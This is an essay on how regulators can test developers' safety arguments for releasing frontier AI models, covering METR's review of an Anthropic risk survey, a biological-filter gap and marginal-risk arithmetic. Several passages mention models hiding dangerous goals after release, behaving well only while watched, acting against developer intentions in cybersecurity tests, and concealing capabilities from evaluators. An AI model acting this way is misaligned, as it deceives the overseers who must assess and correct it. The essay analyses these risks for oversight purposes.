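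The last row also depends on what defenders could have found with older tools. Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the same flaws. If that were true of most of the 10,000 flaws, defenders wouldn't have needed Mythos Preview. The argument about Fable 5 covered only the flaws in one report, so it could be right even if defenders did need Mythos Preview for most of the 10,000. But the developer should have to use the same baseline for attackers and defenders. It could run older models on a random sample of the 10,000 and publish the share they miss.

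The developer could make the other rows checkable by giving an independent body a confidential, dated list of the flaws. The body would later ask the makers which flaws they had confirmed and fixed, and count how many had appeared in attacks in the meantime.

The strongest objection is that, as with the hospital model, the benefit supports giving one group access, not a general release. The head start also helps only if defenders can fix flaws before attackers get similar access. A model can find a flaw in a hospital's scanner in an afternoon, but the manufacturer may take months to test a fix, and the hospital may take another year to install it. If a rival publishes an equally capable model after six months, attackers can use it to find the same flaw before the scanner is fixed.

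Access can also spread by accident. The Next Web reported that Anthropic learned in April that a few contractors at outside vendors had been using models without permission. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the unauthorized access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the model's weights. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that a head start lasts until the official release date.

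### Faults that only use reveals

Developers also argue that real users find faults no laboratory would. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million users who hold one conversation each will almost certainly see it, about ten times on average.

Independent evaluators rely on this kind of evidence. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

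To claim that a release improves safety by exposing faults, a developer would have to list serious faults that users found after earlier releases, and show that its own tests had missed them and that it then fixed them. It would also have to compare a full release with a smaller one. If a smaller release went to 4,000 organisations and each held 1,000 conversations, they would encounter a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations about 40 times, which is plenty for most faults.

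The argument that release helps developers find and fix faults is weakest for the most serious faults. Users discover that a model gives bad tax advice when somebody gets a fine, and the developer can then correct it. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, the fault would be discovered only after the epidemic had started. A model might also behave well because so many people are watching. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle hide dangerous goals for many months after its release, though it thinks this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6.

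This argument also weakens the claim that the model is safe enough to release. A developer that needs the public to find a model's serious faults is admitting that its own tests might have missed them. The admission may be true and even admirable, but it should lower the regulator's confidence in the safety case.

### Staying at the frontier

In its policy, Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic writes that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

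Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic changed this position in February 2026 and now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The claim that releasing a frontier model improves safety is plausible, because some safety research requires detailed access to the inner workings of the best models, and legislators probably listen more to the companies that build them. A developer could support the claim by showing which of its ten most useful safety findings of the past two years it couldn't have made with an older model or as a visitor to another laboratory. The developer should then show that other developers used those findings and that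 their models became safer.

Some of the work clearly doesn't require building a frontier model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluators assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their companies. METR doesn't develop models like these, but it had the companies' cooperation. (A developer can reply that METR has to ask for access and could lose it, while the developer's own researchers can study its models whenever they like.)

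A developer can also do frontier research without releasing a model, as Anthropic's internal use of Model 2 shows. The developer may answer that it needs revenue from releases to pay for research. That is reasonable, but the safety benefit then depends on how it spends the money. If a release earns $5 billion and $100 million of that goes to safety research, the benefit is whatever the $100 million buys, and a regulator could ask whether a government grant would fund the same research with less risk.

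The main problem with this argument is that any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make it, and most developers probably think so. The argument could also support almost any release, as could Anthropic's risk-benefit determination, though Anthropic has tried to set some limits. If Anthropic builds a model that could largely automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If competitors will soon have such a model and all of them have strong protections, Anthropic will delay until it matches those protections. Thezvi points out that neither commitment covers the most likely case, in which a close competitor has weaker protections.

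### When rivals would release something similar anyway

The last common argument is that refusing a release achieves nothing because another developer will offer much the same model. On this view, the risk that matters is the *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, blocking one more will prevent little harm.

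A regulator can check a developer's comparison with a rival model fairly easily when the rival model already exists. Evaluators run both models on the same dangerous tasks, with equal effort, and compare the results. It is harder when the developer says only that a rival would release something soon, because this is a forecast by a company with a stake in the answer. Releasing before the rival also adds risk. If a type of model creates a 2% yearly risk and the rival's version is six months away, releasing now adds about one percentage point of risk, and possibly more if the rival speeds up in response.

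The subtraction in the earlier break-even calculation also applies to the benefit. If a rival is about to offer an equally good model, most of the benefit the developer claims isn't due to its own release.

The combined result of several releases can be bad even when each developer's calculation is accurate. Suppose five developers are deciding whether to release a new type of model. The first release would create a 2% yearly risk of disaster, and each further release would add 0.1 percentage points, because attackers need only one such model.

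| Developers that release | Total yearly risk | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.1 points |

Each developer can truthfully say that if the other four release their models, its own will add only 0.1 percentage points of risk, so all five release. The five claims add up to 0.5 points, but the total risk is 2.4%. No developer takes responsibility for the remaining 1.9 points.

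Risk can also build up when developers take turns releasing models, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A regulator might allow any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. A risk that starts at 1% a year could then reach 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty, even though every release met the rule.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A single developer can't stop the other four, so marginal risk fairly describes its own choice. A regulator with power over all five can choose between a 2.4% risk and none, so it shouldn't treat any of the releases as inevitable. A national regulator is often somewhere in between. If it controls three of the developers and the other two are abroad and will release regardless, refusing all three lowers the risk only from 2.4% to 2.1%. That limited effect is a good argument for an international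 agreement, but it doesn't justify treating the total risk as 0.1%.

### What Anthropic's policy requires when it uses this argument

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, deals with marginal risk directly. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to what others already pose. Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers. Its risk report must then cover:

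- how its models and protections compare with competitors'
- how much those comparisons affected its assessment of risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

These duties come on top of the approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

These rules are better than none. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that such reports let Anthropic signal, even if it decides to proceed, that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high. A regulator would want this information, which few companies volunteer.

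But Anthropic decides whether the risk is high, and so whether the extra duties apply. Every rating in its February report was "low" or "very low", so it didn't have to meet them. The policy also doesn't cap the total risk or require Anthropic to show that its release lowers the total. The five developers in the example could all comply with the policy and still reach 2.4%.

Anthropic can change the rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says Version 3.2, released later in April, gave the trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. By 8 July, the company was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A regulator that relies on a developer's policy should record which version applied to each decision and ask the developer to explain any rule it relaxed shortly before a release.

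### What METR found behind a "very low" rating

Outsiders have been able to check a few of Anthropic's safety claims. One was the claim in its February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was "very low". Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail.

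The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would have been the same if all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, which is not "very low".

The count also improved after Anthropic followed up with some participants. At first, 11 people chose "unlikely" and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone,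 but it saw only summaries of the conversations, and it thought that following up only on the alarming answers could bias the result.

METR had several other reservations. The survey's title and wording could have nudged people to understate the model's abilities. METR's experiment with programmers had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly. The question was also too narrow, because AI could greatly speed up research and create much of the danger while humans still chose the direction. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that AI research would be automated first.

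METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

So the developer's conclusion was probably right, but its evidence didn't establish it. A regulator should record these as separate findings. If the regulator accepts weak evidence because the conclusion is right, the developer can submit the same survey next year for a much more capable model. The months of public use came after the release, so a regulator deciding beforehand couldn't have used them as evidence.

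METR could find the miscounted answer only because Anthropic told it about the follow-ups. Anthropic also shared its internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI progress, and the survey questions. These disclosures suggest candour, but the two had agreed that Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants to limit this power to redactions in future. As in the antidepressant case, the public can't tell whether it is seeing every review as long as a developer has a veto.

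### The rating that Anthropic corrected

Another part of the February report turned out to be wrong because the report hadn't considered the platforms on which contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In August it disclosed that these filters hadn't covered the contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and held around 133 million exchanges.

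Anthropic therefore restated the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the corrected rating covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In the same report, Anthropic separately raised its current rating for models acting against their developer's intentions from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

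To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 safety-testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

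This is decent but limited evidence. By the 3/n rule, finding no problems in a sample of 30 conversations can't rule out a problem in up to about a tenth of the conversations the sample came from. The search also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise harmful requests, so it could have missed some. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but also writes that discovering it makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

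The February rating was too low because Anthropic had left a place where people used its models off the list of places to check. It hadn't misreported any test result. An outside reader couldn't have spotted the omission from the report's reasoning, and METR's review covered only the section on automated research. A regulator should therefore ask for an inventory of everywhere a model runs and everyone who can use it, and compare that inventory with computing bills and contracts. Releasing a model also doesn't guarantee that its developer learns from its use. Anthropic kept no records of what its filters would have caught in the same 133 million exchanges, so for eleven months nobody could learn from them.

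The company disclosed all this itself, which did some harm to its reputation, and thezvi wouldn't have expected it to reveal so much. It also asked another Claude model to criticize the report and published the criticism, including the remark that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but a company determined to hide things would have cut that remark.

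A developer that discloses failures may still not have disclosed all of them. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't fully answered whether the three break-ins it found in its test runs were the only ones. Anthropic may not know. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so if a regulator simply counted admitted failures, the most open company would look the most dangerous. The regulator would do better to penalise a failure it discovers itself much more heavily than one the developer reports promptly, and to ask every developer whether it has looked for the same gap.

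### Which standards carry over

| Standard from other fields | For safety claims about frontier models | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State a claim that could fail, with a baseline | Carries over unchanged | "Hospitals will fix critical flaws twice as fast" is as testable as a claim about migraines |
| Hand over all results, and correct mistakes | Carries over unchanged | The survey and the missing platforms both changed how far people could trust a rating |
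| Let the checker publish without the firm's permission | Carries over unchanged | A veto makes favourable reviews hard to interpret |
| Test the product before approval | Needs adapting | Tests can't cover every use, so the developer needs a safety case that lists its assumptions and changes when the model does |
| Count only what the approval adds | Needs adapting | Marginal risk must appear beside the total risk from all developers |
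| Confirm the result after approval | Needs adapting | A staged release can reveal common faults, but not one that first appears as a disaster |
| Know how often the test gives a wrong answer | Can't be met now for catastrophes | There are no past cases from which to measure the error rate |
| Rule out a serious hidden defect | Can't be met now for the most capable models | Evaluators can't be sure that a model has shown them everything it can do |
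| Compare with a control group | Can't be met now for the claim about staying at the frontier | Nobody can observe the same industry without that developer |

The defenders-first claim comes closest to meeting an ordinary standard of proof, because software makers can count and date their fixes. A regulator could reasonably give it weight within a year of asking for the right records. The claim about staying at the frontier is furthest from meeting that standard, and the regulator should give it no weight in a release decision until the developer can tie it to particular research that others have used.
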